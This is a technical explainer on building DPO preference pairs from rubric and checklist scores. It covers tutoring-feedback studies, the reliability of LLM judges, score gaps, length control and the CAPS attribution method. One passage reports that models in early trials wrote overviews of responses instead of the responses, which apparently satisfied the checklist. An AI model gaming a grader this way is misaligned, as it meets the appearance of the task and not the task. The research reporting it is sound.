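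Any two messages for the same question also appear in both orders. For the student who answered 2/5, the message about adding the bottoms is chosen and the message about multiplying is rejected. For the student who answered 1/6, the two are swapped. The policy therefore gains nothing by favoring the longer or warmer message regardless of the student's answer. In the earlier DPO example, a 5-nat disadvantage for the chosen text raised the loss by more than a 5-nat advantage lowered it. A policy that always favored one of the two messages by 5 nats would get both results, so its total loss would rise.

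The method requires good feedback on several mistakes for each question, which few datasets have. It also teaches only whether a message fits the student's answer, since both messages are competent feedback in the same style. Occasionally a message written for one wrong answer suits another equally well, which makes the label arbitrary. Scarlatos and colleagues say only that the matching message is "almost always" better suited.

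### What the training changed

Scarlatos and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 to imitate the teachers' messages. They then used DPO to train one version on the scored pairs alone and another on the scored pairs and the hard negatives. The table gives GPT-4's marks on new questions. The last row shows the average score of the correct messages, which is the overall score divided by the share of correct messages, since incorrect ones score 0.

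| Criterion | Fine-tuning only | With scored pairs | With hard negatives added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no incorrect statement | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Does not reveal the answer | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Suggests how to improve | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Identifies the student's error | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Has an encouraging tone | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Overall score | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Average score of correct messages | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

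The scored pairs mostly taught the policy to include a suggestion and sound encouraging, which are easy to learn. Correctness rose by only 5 points, even though the formula gives it so much weight. The hard-negative pairs raised correctness by another 7 points and left the quality of correct messages about the same, so they improved the overall score only by making more messages correct. Tone became less encouraging, perhaps because teachers wrote both messages in each added pair and the pairs didn't favor warmth.

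The difference is visible in the responses to the marbles question from the previous section, where a student took 1/4 to be twice as much as 6/8. The policy trained on scored pairs alone produced a wrong diagnosis, that the student had simplified 6/8 to 1/2, followed by several helpful-sounding questions. The policy trained with hard negatives produced the correct diagnosis, that the student had found 8/4 = 2, and a note that 6/8 needed simplifying.

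Even the best version made an incorrect statement in 23% of its messages. Scarlatos and colleagues found that most failures, for every method, came from not working out what the student had done wrong. Preference pairs can reward a correct diagnosis, but they do little for a model that can't make one. The best version's overall score of 0.71 is close to the teachers' 0.73, but GPT-4 gave both scores and had also labelled the scored preference pairs.

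### How reliable the judge was

Scarlatos and colleagues checked GPT-4's marks against those of two people on 80 messages from the pool. The two people, one of them a graduate student with extensive teaching experience, did not know who had written the messages or how GPT-4 had marked them. On average, GPT-4 agreed with them on 76% of marks. Agreement was highest on whether a message revealed the answer (91%) and lowest on whether it identified the student's error (68%). GPT-4's overall scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the human scores, compared with 0.40 for two automatic measures of similarity to the teacher's message.

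Some of this disagreement is because the task is hard. The two people also disagreed with each other fairly often, especially about tone, so no judge could have matched both perfectly.

The direction of GPT-4's errors matters more for building pairs. It tended to accept convincing-sounding feedback that misidentified the student's mistake or gave a bad suggestion, mostly when checking the feedback required a calculation. In one question, a shop takes 20% off a jacket, and a loyalty card takes a further 10% off the reduced price. The correct total reduction is 28%, but the student answered 8%. GPT-4 accepted feedback that attributed this answer to adding the two discounts, although adding them gives 30%.

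When GPT-4 credited a message with identifying the student's error, the human annotators agreed only 56% of the time. A fluent misdiagnosis can therefore become the chosen text in a pair, which trains the policy to write more like it. The hard negatives avoid this problem because their labels don't depend on GPT-4, which may be why they improved correctness more.

### Multiplying by correctness

A plain average can let style outweigh truth. For example, a warm message might identify the student's error and suggest a next step without revealing the answer, but also claim that 2/5 is greater than 1/2. It meets four of the five criteria, for an average of 0.8. A blunt message that only identifies the error meets three, because it is also correct and doesn't reveal the answer, for an average of 0.6. Under the plain average, the false message would be the chosen text. With the multiplier, it scores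 0 and the blunt message becomes the chosen text.

The multiplier also makes the judge's mistakes about correctness matter more. A wrong mark for correctness can change the score by as much as 1, compared with at most 0.2 for tone. GPT-4 sometimes rejected accurate feedback, which put good messages at the bottom of the pool. All incorrect messages also tie at 0, so the policy never learns to prefer a small slip to a completely wrong explanation.

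Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, ran a controlled test of how to combine scores, although not on explanations. Outputs in their task had to be feasible and have the right mass. They built sets of 4,000 pairs from the same pool with the same scoring model. For one set, they ranked candidates by the sum of the two scores, and for another, they used feasibility as a hard gate. After DPO, outputs met both requirements 13.4% of the time with the sum and 31.1% with the gate. The gate brought no such gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

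Their analysis suggests that the gate helped because it produced pairs whose chosen and rejected outputs differed substantially in both feasibility and mass. With the sum, they differed a lot in feasibility but very little in mass, so the policy had little chance to learn the mass requirement. A weighted sum that gave feasibility a tenth of the weight did as well as the gate (31.2%). A developer using correctness as a gate should still check that the pairs differ on the other criteria. If every pair sets a correct explanation against an incorrect one, the policy may learn little about what makes one correct explanation better than another.

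In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a less strict filter to choose pairs for training a model that answers questions about images. They divide each rubric into essential and additional criteria. A chosen response must earn full marks on the essential criteria, except that it may earn partial credit on one. A rejected response must fail at least one essential criterion or earn only partial credit on at least two. Removing these requirements lowered the trained model's average on their own benchmark from 61.0 to 58.4, a larger drop than removing any other rule caused.

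Checking only the final answer is much less effective than using rubrics. When Yu and colleagues selected pairs by outcome alone, the average on three public benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 75.8, while selecting them with rubrics raised it to 82.7. They didn't isolate the cause, but selecting by outcome could favor a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. This would be a serious problem for explanations, because their purpose is to give the reasoning.

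### Pairs from checklists

Scarlatos and colleagues used one rubric for every question, whereas Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used a different one for each of 130,000 real user requests. A large model looked at responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and turned that list into yes-or-no requirements weighted by importance. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each request. The judge scored each response on every requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the scores were averaged. If code could check a requirement, such as the number of commas, the program's verdict counted as much as the judge's average.

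The response with the higher weighted average became the chosen text. Viswanathan and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one requirement. The table compares the results with two other ways of labelling the policy's responses. The first three benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general usefulness.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
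|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source of labels that improved all five results, though the Skywork model did much better on AlpacaEval. The most informative comparison is with the same judge used without the checklist, because it also gave 25 scores per response and did worse on every benchmark. On FollowBench, the score for content requirements rose from 60.0 to 66.4. Content requirements are closer than format requirements to what an explanation needs, but none of the benchmarks tests whether anyone understands the answer.

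The gains also depended on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen on ordinary conversations, adding checklist pairs lowered its FollowBench score from 55.8 to 51.7.

The Skywork model predicted existing preference labels better than the checklist did (89.9% against 80.7% on difficult chat questions), but it led to worse results on all three instruction benchmarks. So a more accurate labeller doesn't always produce a better policy, at least when the test labels reflect a different idea of quality.

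### How large a gap to require

Two more pipelines help compare the remaining choices. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes training a family of Japanese and English models. Its judge gives one helpfulness score from 1 to 10, without separate criteria, but the rules for selecting pairs would work equally well with a rubric. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) run three rounds of sampling, scoring and DPO, using a rubric with six criteria and scores from 0 to 6.

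| Study | Candidates per prompt | Pairs formed | Minimum gap | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlatos and colleagues | 4: one teacher, three from other models | All without a tie, plus hard negatives | Any difference | None |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 2 from the policy | One | Top 40% by largest gap on one criterion | A criterion against excess material |
| Yu and colleagues | 32 from the policy | Up to 4, with the widest gaps | 5 weighted points | A request for brevity, in one experiment |
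| Liu and colleagues | 4 from the policy | Best against worst | 2 points out of 10 | Length ratio of at most 1.5 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 5 from the policy, 1 from a stronger model | All high scorers against lower ones | Usually 2 points out of 6 | None |

A minimum gap between scores protects against noise in the judge's marks. In the four-message example, the messages that scored 1.0 and 0.8 differ by a single criterion, and GPT-4's marks for individual criteria matched people's only 68% to 91% of the time. Scoring them again might easily reverse their order. Requiring a gap of at least 0.4 would drop that pair and keep the other four.

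*DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to transcribe documents, gives another reason for dropping near-ties. When the chosen and rejected responses are close in quality, the updates that raise the probability of one and lower that of the other can become similar and work against each other. This applies most clearly when the two texts are similar. Explanations with different strengths can also tie, but then the problem is that the rubric doesn't clearly favor either.

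Requiring a larger score gap leaves fewer pairs. When Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum gap from 1 point to 5, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. Across that range, the rate at which a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length, changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. They trained only once at each setting, so this difference could be chance. Yu and colleagues also found little benefit in making gaps as wide as possible. Among pairs at least 5 points apart, choosing the widest gaps gave an average of 61.0, choosing at random gave 60.8, and choosing the narrowest gave 60.0. The size of the gap may therefore matter less than expected, though neither study tested explanations.

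Wide score gaps also make it harder to teach one particular quality. In Yu and colleagues' rubrics, a criterion is worth at most 3 points, so responses 5 points apart differ on at least two criteria, and probably in other ways as well. An explanation that is better in nearly every respect is a reliable chosen text, but the pair gives the policy little indication of which difference matters.

Viswanathan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking for a large gap on one requirement, but their rule can keep pairs with nearly equal overall scores. Suppose two requirements have equal weight, and one response scores 100 and 0 on them while the other scores 0 and 90. The pair is likely to be kept because both gaps are large, but the averages are 50 and 45, so a little noise could reverse the label. A developer could keep a pair only if the responses differ clearly both on some requirement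 and in total.

A score gap also doesn't guarantee that the chosen text is good. Under Scarlatos and colleagues' scoring, a message that is correct but meets no other criterion can beat an incorrect one by 0.2 to 0. Liu and colleagues require the best response to score more than 6 out of 10, and Tsai and colleagues require at least 5 out of 6. These minimums stop the policy from imitating the best of a bad set, but they also remove the questions that the policy answers worst. *DharmaOCR* keeps some pairs in which neither response is good, on the grounds that a large difference still shows the model what to avoid.

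Having the judge score each response several times can also reduce noise. Yu and colleagues score each one three times and take the median for each criterion. In Viswanathan and colleagues' study, 25 scores per requirement took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while five took 40 hours. Five scores gave similar results on two benchmarks, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent, especially for requirements about content.

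### Where the candidates come from

Most of the later studies sample candidates from the policy itself, so the pairs contain mistakes that the policy makes and both texts are in its style. When different writers supply the candidates, quality can be confounded with style. If the teachers' messages usually win, for example, the policy can lower its loss by copying the teachers' brevity and bluntness as well as their accuracy.

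Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe an extreme case from safety training. They first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses to unsafe requests. The model gave this wording a very low probability, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. These problems went away when they instead used refusals that the model wrote itself, guided by a system prompt. They don't give figures for the comparison, and refusals are much more uniform than explanations. But a developer who uses expert explanations as chosen texts could have a similar problem if the experts write very differently from the policy.

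Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen texts can reduce the mismatch. Scarlatos and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 on the teachers' messages and used the resulting model as the reference, which worked better than starting from the original Llama 2. Yu and colleagues tried the same approach on pairs that other researchers had collected for a different family of models. They reported that training was more stable and reached a lower loss than with DPO alone, but they did not present this as evidence of better answers.

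Relying entirely on the policy also limits quality, because the chosen text can't be better than the policy's best attempt. Drawing more samples may not help much. Tsai and colleagues varied the number of samples from one to seven, and the length-adjusted win rate changed by at most 2.1 points. A larger pool also makes it more likely that the judge has overrated the top-scoring explanation.

Adding a stronger model's answer to the pool can give the policy better examples to learn from. Tsai and colleagues included an answer from GPT-4o, which could rank above or below the policy's own. In one set of experiments, the full procedure reached a length-adjusted win rate of 43.9%. Variants without GPT-4o's answers, or in which only those answers could be the chosen text, scored 6 to 10 points lower. Always treating GPT-4o's answer as better than the policy's gave 35.2%. This suggests that a stronger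 model's answers are useful but shouldn't automatically be preferred.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because GPT-4o wrote the added answers, scored the candidates and judged the final results. Tsai and colleagues allowed for part of this problem by accepting a one-point gap when the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o tends to rate its own writing highly.

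### Controlling length

Without length control, the chosen texts may be longer on average, and the policy may learn to write more. Over three rounds, the average response from Tsai and colleagues' Llama model grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, and the average from their Mistral model grew from 1,375 to 7,506. Length-adjusted win rates also rose, so the improvement may not have been due to length alone, but a student who asks how to add 1/2 and 1/3 probably doesn't want an explanation five times as long.

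Liu and colleagues drop any pair in which one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the other. Explanation A has about 1.7 times as many words as explanation B, so the filter would drop this pair if it counted words. The 100-word limit mentioned earlier would keep the pair, and would have no effect on most short explanations.

Dropping the pair removes a confounder, but it also removes useful information. A is longer partly because it says why adding the bottoms fails, which B leaves out. A strict filter could remove many pairs that teach the policy to include a missing step. It could also leave a length bias, since the chosen text might be 40% longer in every remaining pair. Counting how often the chosen text is longer would reveal this. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison with and without the filter, so its effect on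 their models is unknown.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues controlled length before scoring by asking the policy to write concise candidates, so that both texts in a pair followed the same instruction. The instruction alone lowered the model's average from 59.5 to 52.4, apparently because the responses left out things that mattered. After training on pairs of these shorter responses, the model reached 61.0 while still following the instruction. With this method, a longer explanation doesn't have to lose or be thrown out, but some of the shorter candidates have to be good enough to deserve to win.

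Viswanathan and colleagues instead put the restriction in the rubric. In early trials, their models sometimes wrote an overview of a response rather than the response itself, which apparently satisfied the checklist. They therefore added one requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. The response had to answer the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suited the context. This can allow a long explanation when the length is useful, but it depends on the judge recognising what is excessive, and it combines concision and tone in a single mark.

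### Using the same explanation more than once

Scoring takes a lot of resources, and comparing every candidate with every other gets the most pairs from the scores. In the four-message example, the best message is the chosen text in three of the five pairs. If the teacher wrote it, the hard negatives add three more pairs in which it is chosen. The policy then has six opportunities to learn that message's wording, which may have little to do with why the message is good.

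Yu and colleagues allow each response to appear at most twice in the whole dataset. Without this limit, their model's average fell from 61.0 to 59.3. The limit reduces the number of pairs, and it can force a developer to use the second-best explanation when the best has already appeared twice. This may help if it means the policy is trained on more than one good way to explain something.

The hard negatives reuse texts with less of this risk, because each teacher's message is also rejected when it doesn't fit the student's answer. *DharmaOCR* applies a different rule to broken outputs, such as text that repeats itself endlessly, and keeps them as rejected examples as long as they aren't the chosen text in another pair.

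Tsai and colleagues also reuse whole pairs. In each round of training, they mix in pairs from the previous round, up to 30% of that round's total, and smaller shares from earlier rounds. They do this to preserve what the policy has already learned, and leaving the old pairs out lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 6 to 10 points. But the old pairs keep their original labels and contain texts from earlier versions of the policy, so they may correct mistakes the policy no longer makes.

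## Making pairs that differ on one chosen criterion

The best and worst explanations in a pool usually differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. A developer who wants to teach one quality can instead find or write two explanations that differ on that criterion and little else. For the student who answered 2/5, the chosen text might be explanation A, which begins "You added the tops together and the bottoms together". The rejected text might be the same explanation with "added" changed to "multiplied", which makes the diagnosis wrong but leaves the length, tone and structure as they were.

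The small difference also focuses the DPO update on the changed word and what follows it. A text's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Tokens before the first difference contribute equally to both gains in the DPO loss, so they cancel. The changed word does contribute, and the words after it may too, because they follow different beginnings. With explanations A and B, nearly every word contributes, including "Wrong." The policy could still learn only to favor the word "added", so, as with the hard negatives, the dataset also needs examples of students who did multiply.

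### Revising a weak answer

One way to make such pairs is to improve an answer the policy has already written. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call their version CLAIR. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts, then asked GPT-4-turbo to revise each answer with as few changes as possible. They used the revision as the chosen text and the original as the rejected one. In one case, Llama had written that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected this to three and kept the outline, but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

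They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same prompts. In the first, a judge chose between two of the policy's own answers. In the second, the judge chose between answers from other models. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer, which was automatically preferred to the policy's. The table shows how many tokens the two answers in a pair shared and the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

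| Source of the pairs | Tokens shared | Change with DPO | Best change with any training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Judge, policy's own answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Judge, other models' answers | 18% | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| Fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 |

The first and last rows give the most informative comparison because GPT-4-turbo produced the chosen text in both. Revising the policy's answer worked much better than replacing it, which suggests that the unrelated differences in the replacement answers did harm.

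The evidence for using CLAIR with ordinary DPO is weaker. Its gain of 7.65 points came from a different loss, APO-zero, which in the notation used for DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero separately raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. DPO controls only the difference between the two, so both can fall. With DPO, the CLAIR pairs did worse than judged pairs of the policy's own answers on this version of the benchmark, and about as well on a later version (gains of 5.05 and 5.20). All these figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, so they are higher than a typical checkpoint's. The average gain for CLAIR with APO-zero was 2.93 points.

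CLAIR also doesn't isolate a single criterion, because the reviser is told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. After DPO on the revisions, responses were on average 966 characters longer, so the model may also have learned from the pairs to write longer responses. A developer could ask the reviser to add only a missing diagnosis and keep the length the same. The 43% in the table measures only the token overlap between the two texts, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the overlap between the intended and actual reasons for a preference.

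### Writing to opposite instructions

A model can also write both texts, one to do well on a rubric and the other to do badly. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, gave teacher models a task, a rubric and a target, such as a low score or an extremely high one. The teachers could do this reliably. A separate judge gave DeepSeek-R1's texts an average of 14.1 out of 100 when the target was a low score and 96.3 when it was an extremely high one. Texts written without the rubric averaged 80.1.

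Each pair enters the dataset twice, under opposite system prompts. For example, one of Gallego's rubrics rewards unconventional writing, so the teacher writes a fragmented, absurd film review and a plain one. The fragmented review is the chosen text when the system prompt specifies absurdity, and the plain review is chosen when it specifies clear, conventional prose. The policy therefore learns to follow the instruction rather than prefer one style everywhere.

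Describing the reader in the system prompt could help with the disagreement over whether an explanation should give the answer. An explanation that withholds the answer could be the chosen text when the prompt describes a student who will try again, and the rejected text when it describes someone checking finished work.

Gallego trained five models on 900 examples drawn from four rubrics and three target levels. Training raised the share of responses in the score range that the instruction called for from 52–68% to 76–83%. The test used the same rubrics as the training, so it shows that the models learned these instructions but not that their writing improved more generally. Swapping the labels rules out a blanket preference for length, as it did with the hard negatives, but the policy could still learn to write long responses whenever the instruction asks for a style in which the teacher's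 responses were long. A whole rubric usually covers several qualities, so a developer who wants to teach only one would need a rubric with a single criterion.

### Breaking one criterion on purpose

The most direct way to isolate a criterion is to take a good explanation and spoil it in one respect. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, did this for feedback on mathematics. They treated solutions written by language models as students' work. GPT-5 responded to each of 5,878 wrong solutions, and GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each response, which made 29,390 pairs. Each version was meant to fail one criterion:

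- The response is factually correct and relevant.
- It shows that the solution contains a mistake.
- It addresses the student's actual misunderstanding.
- It doesn't give away the final answer.
- Its wording is clear.

When Petukhova and colleagues read the pairs for the last criterion, clarity, they found that many of the supposedly unclear versions were paraphrases that taught as well as the originals. They gave these pairs half the weight of the others during training, which reduced the noise but didn't remove it. Rubrik leaves out clarity for a similar reason. A criterion probably isn't ready for this method if a model can't reliably write text that violates it.

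Training on the pairs had mixed effects on accuracy. Petukhova and colleagues compared models before and after DPO in nine configurations, which differed in the model and in whether it was given the correct solution or told if the student was right. As judged by GPT-5, the share of factually correct responses rose by 0.3 to 4.6 points in six configurations and fell by 10 to 18 points in the other three. In each of those three, most of the drop came from responses to students who had solved the problem correctly. Every preference pair concerned a wrong student solution, so the models may have learned to find a mistake even when there was none. The earlier supervised training included correct student solutions to guard against this.

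Petukhova and colleagues found that their best Qwen3-8B version still often copied a wrong number from the problem or from the student's work. To target this error, they made 20,000 more pairs by changing numbers in good responses, then repeated the DPO stage. The share of factually correct responses rose from 60.1% to 70.1% overall, and from 42.6% to 57.0% when the student was wrong. The larger dataset may account for some of the gain, but the new pairs probably helped because the altered responses contained the same kind of error the model was making.

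It is less clear that people noticed. Ten annotators, all students or professors of language processing, preferred the final model to the version without DPO in 35.3% of comparisons. The rest were ties or favored the version without DPO.

### Edits that change too much

A model asked to change one thing often changes others. *RATE* (2024), which measures how much an attribute affects a reward model's score, reverses the edit to check for this. Suppose a model deletes the diagnosis from a set of explanations and then puts it back. If it changed nothing else, the restored explanations should score about the same as the originals. If they consistently score higher, the model has probably also polished the prose, and a pair made from an original and its single edit would differ in polish too.

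In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) expect edits to have side effects and add training examples to counteract them. A language model lists the qualities that should determine which answer is better, called causal attributes. It then degrades one of these in a good answer or improves it in a weak one, and the better version becomes the chosen text. To discourage attention to length and style, they also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. For example, explanation A and a degraded copy are equally useless as answers to "Why do leaves change color?", so the longer one shouldn't score higher.

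Their system trains reward models, which give each answer a score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two scores, each tie adds this to the loss:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and rises to about 0.813 when they differ by 1 in either direction. With Gemma-2-9B, one type of reward model reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better answer, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method of reducing the influence of irrelevant features. Every version trained with ties did better than one trained only on the edited pairs, which suggests that careful editing doesn't remove all the confounders. DPO's loss has no term for ties, so a developer would have to add one like this, and it is an open question whether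 that would help.

Deleting a feature can also make an unnecessary criterion look important. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. The proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. Editing a good answer to break this criterion removes both steps and leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is clearly worse because it gives no reason. But an answer could also break the criterion and still give a good reason, by noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3.

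Yang and colleagues therefore add a second test, in which a model writes the best answer it can while breaking the criterion, then edits that answer to comply. They accept a criterion only if complying improves the answer in both tests. They use these tests to choose rubric criteria rather than to build DPO pairs, which would have the same problem. If the rejected text is just the chosen text with its reasoning cut out, the policy may learn to include reasoning of any kind.

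### Large differences without a criterion

Some developers get good results without isolating one criterion. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes pairs in which the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. An earlier attempt had failed, perhaps because most of the responses came from capable models and were too similar in quality. The developers found that widening the difference in quality was critical. They also limited length as a confounder, allowing a difference of at most 100 tokens between the two responses in their chat data.

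In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) also pair answers from a stronger and a weaker model, but they don't assume that the stronger model's answer is better. Two other models score both answers on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety, and the researchers keep a pair only if both scorers prefer the same answer. The resulting reward model can explain its preference on each criterion. The two answers may still differ on all five criteria, so the method labels pairs more carefully but doesn't isolate one criterion.

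*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected ones worse helps little once the difference between them is large enough. If so, spoiling an explanation skilfully can't make up for starting with a mediocre one.

These findings don't rule out narrow pairs. Pairs that differ widely suit a policy that needs to improve in general, but they are much less useful for teaching a policy to diagnose errors without also making its explanations longer or warmer.

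### From a criterion to a set of pairs

Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (CAPS), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, avoids editing. It generates prompts for which a criterion should matter, collects many independent responses, and looks for pairs in which the difference on the criterion is large compared with the difference in overall quality. For one criterion, the procedure is as follows:

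1. A model writes prompts that call for the criterion without stating it. There are ten prompts per general or legal criterion, and two per medical one.
2. Models of different sizes, sampled at several temperatures, write 20 responses to each prompt.
3. A rubric judge, which sees the criterion, scores each response on it from 1 to 10.
4. A blind judge, which doesn't see the criterion, scores the overall quality of each response from 1 to 10.
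5. The activation test discards prompts where meeting the criterion doesn't go with a moderate improvement in the blind scores.
6. The attribution ratio filters the remaining pairs and helps to rank them.

Each judge scores every response three times, and the median score is used. The policy is then trained on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO, without being given the criterion.

The legal data include a pair of responses that reach the same correct answer but explain it differently. In the prompt, a painter runs an unregistered studio, borrows 200,000 yuan in its name, and moves most of its assets to a friend. The lender wants the painter to repay the loan personally, and both responses correctly say that the painter must. The chosen one cites the rule that founders of unregistered organisations have unlimited liability. The rejected one relies on a doctrine about abusing a company's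 separate legal status, which doesn't apply because the studio was never a company. The rubric judge, which had the correct rule, gave them 9 and 5, while the blind judge gave them 9 and 7.

### The activation test

The test first sorts the responses to a prompt by their rubric scores. Those above 7 meet the criterion, those below 7 violate it, and those at exactly 7 are left out. Each group needs at least two responses. The test then compares the groups' blind scores using Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

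$$d = \frac{\bar{b}^{+} - \bar{b}^{-}}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n^{+}-1)\,v^{+} + (n^{-}-1)\,v^{-}}{n^{+}+n^{-}-2}}$$

- $\bar{b}^{+}$ and $\bar{b}^{-}$ are the average blind scores of the responses that meet and violate the criterion.
- $n^{+}$ and $n^{-}$ are the numbers of responses in the two groups.
- $v^{+}$ and $v^{-}$ are the variances of the blind scores within each group.
- $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within the groups.

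Suppose the criterion is naming the student's error. Three explanations that meet it get blind scores of 9, 8 and 7, and three that violate it get 8, 7 and 6. The averages are 8 and 7 and both variances are 1, so $s_p = 1$ and $d = 1$. CAPS keeps prompts with $d$ between 0.5 and 2.0, so it keeps this one. If the second group had scored 6, 5 and 4, $d$ would be 3 and CAPS would drop the prompt.

The upper limit on $d$ is there because very large values often come from trivial differences, such as answering in the wrong language, or from groups whose scores barely vary. Scores of 7, 7, 7 against 6, 6, 6 make $s_p$ zero and $d$ infinite, although the groups are only a point apart. But the limit could also discard prompts where the criterion matters most, such as those where a false statement ruins an otherwise good explanation.

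Using the blind scores avoids a circular test, since the rubric judge would score the first group higher on the criterion. But $d$ still measures only an association. The responses come from models of different sizes, and a larger model may be more likely to name the error and also write better explanations for other reasons. In that case $d$ would be positive even if naming the error did not improve the explanation. The samples are also small, so with ten responses per group and roughly normal scores, about one in seven prompts where the criterion makes no difference would pass by chance.

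A more basic limit is that CAPS can teach only what the blind judge already rewards. For example, if the criterion is withholding the answer, a judge that isn't told the student is about to try again may rate an explanation higher for including the sum. Then $d$ is negative, every prompt fails, and CAPS drops the criterion. Putting the student's situation in the prompt would help only if the judge gives it enough weight.

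### The attribution ratio

A prompt that passes can still produce pairs that differ mostly in something else. For each pair, let $\Delta_A$ be the gap between the two rubric scores and $\Delta_B$ the gap between the two blind scores. The attribution ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and can otherwise be ignored. In the painter's case, $\Delta_A = 9 - 5 = 4$ and $\Delta_B = 9 - 7 = 2$, so the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If the rubric gap were 3 and the blind gap 4, the ratio would be 0.75. With gaps of 2 and 5 it would be 0.4, which suggests that the texts differ mainly in other ways.

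CAPS requires a ratio of at least 0.6, a blind gap of 1 to 5 points, and a blind score of at least 6 for the chosen response. Each response can appear in at most two pairs, and each prompt can supply at most five pairs.

With these settings, the threshold has little effect. The medians are whole numbers, so a response that meets the criterion scores at least 8 and one that violates it scores at most 6. The rubric gap is therefore at least 2. The blind gap is at most 5, so the ratio falls below 0.6 only when the rubric gap is 2 and the blind gap is 4 or 5. A threshold of 0.4 would exclude almost nothing, and in the medical experiments it did as well as 0.6 (45.4 against 45.3 on HealthBench).

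The order in which CAPS picks pairs may matter more. It ranks them by the ratio times the blind gap, which has a simpler form. Leaving out $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{AR} \times \Delta_B = \frac{\Delta_A\,\Delta_B}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)} = \min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)$$

because the product of two numbers is the larger times the smaller. The ranking score is therefore just the smaller of the two gaps. The painter's pair scores 2, while the pair with gaps of 3 and 4 scores 3 and ranks higher despite its lower ratio. A pair with gaps of 8 and 2 ranks level with one whose gaps are both 2, so once the rubric gap is as large as the blind gap, making it larger brings no further credit. The formula looks for pairs that are clearly different on both scores, which is sensible, but it doesn't put the purest contrasts first.

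### How length can pass both tests

The ratio compares the sizes of two gaps but doesn't show that the difference on the criterion caused the difference in quality. Suppose explanation C is 150 words long and names the student's error, while explanation D is 40 words long and doesn't. The rubric judge gives them 9 and 5, and the blind judge 8 and 6. These gaps are the same as in the painter's case, so the ratio is again 1.

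Suppose the blind judge simply scores longer answers higher. It would still give C an 8 with the diagnosis deleted and D a 6 with a diagnosis added. Length caused the whole blind gap, yet the pair has the highest possible ratio. The activation test wouldn't detect this if the longer explanations in the pool usually name the error, because explanations that name the error would then tend to get higher blind scores too.

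In one of Wang and colleagues' own examples, the responses differ in length as well as in the chosen criterion, variety. The prompt asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the chosen response has about twice as many phrases as the rejected one. They attribute the preference to variety, but a model could learn to prefer length from this pair equally well.

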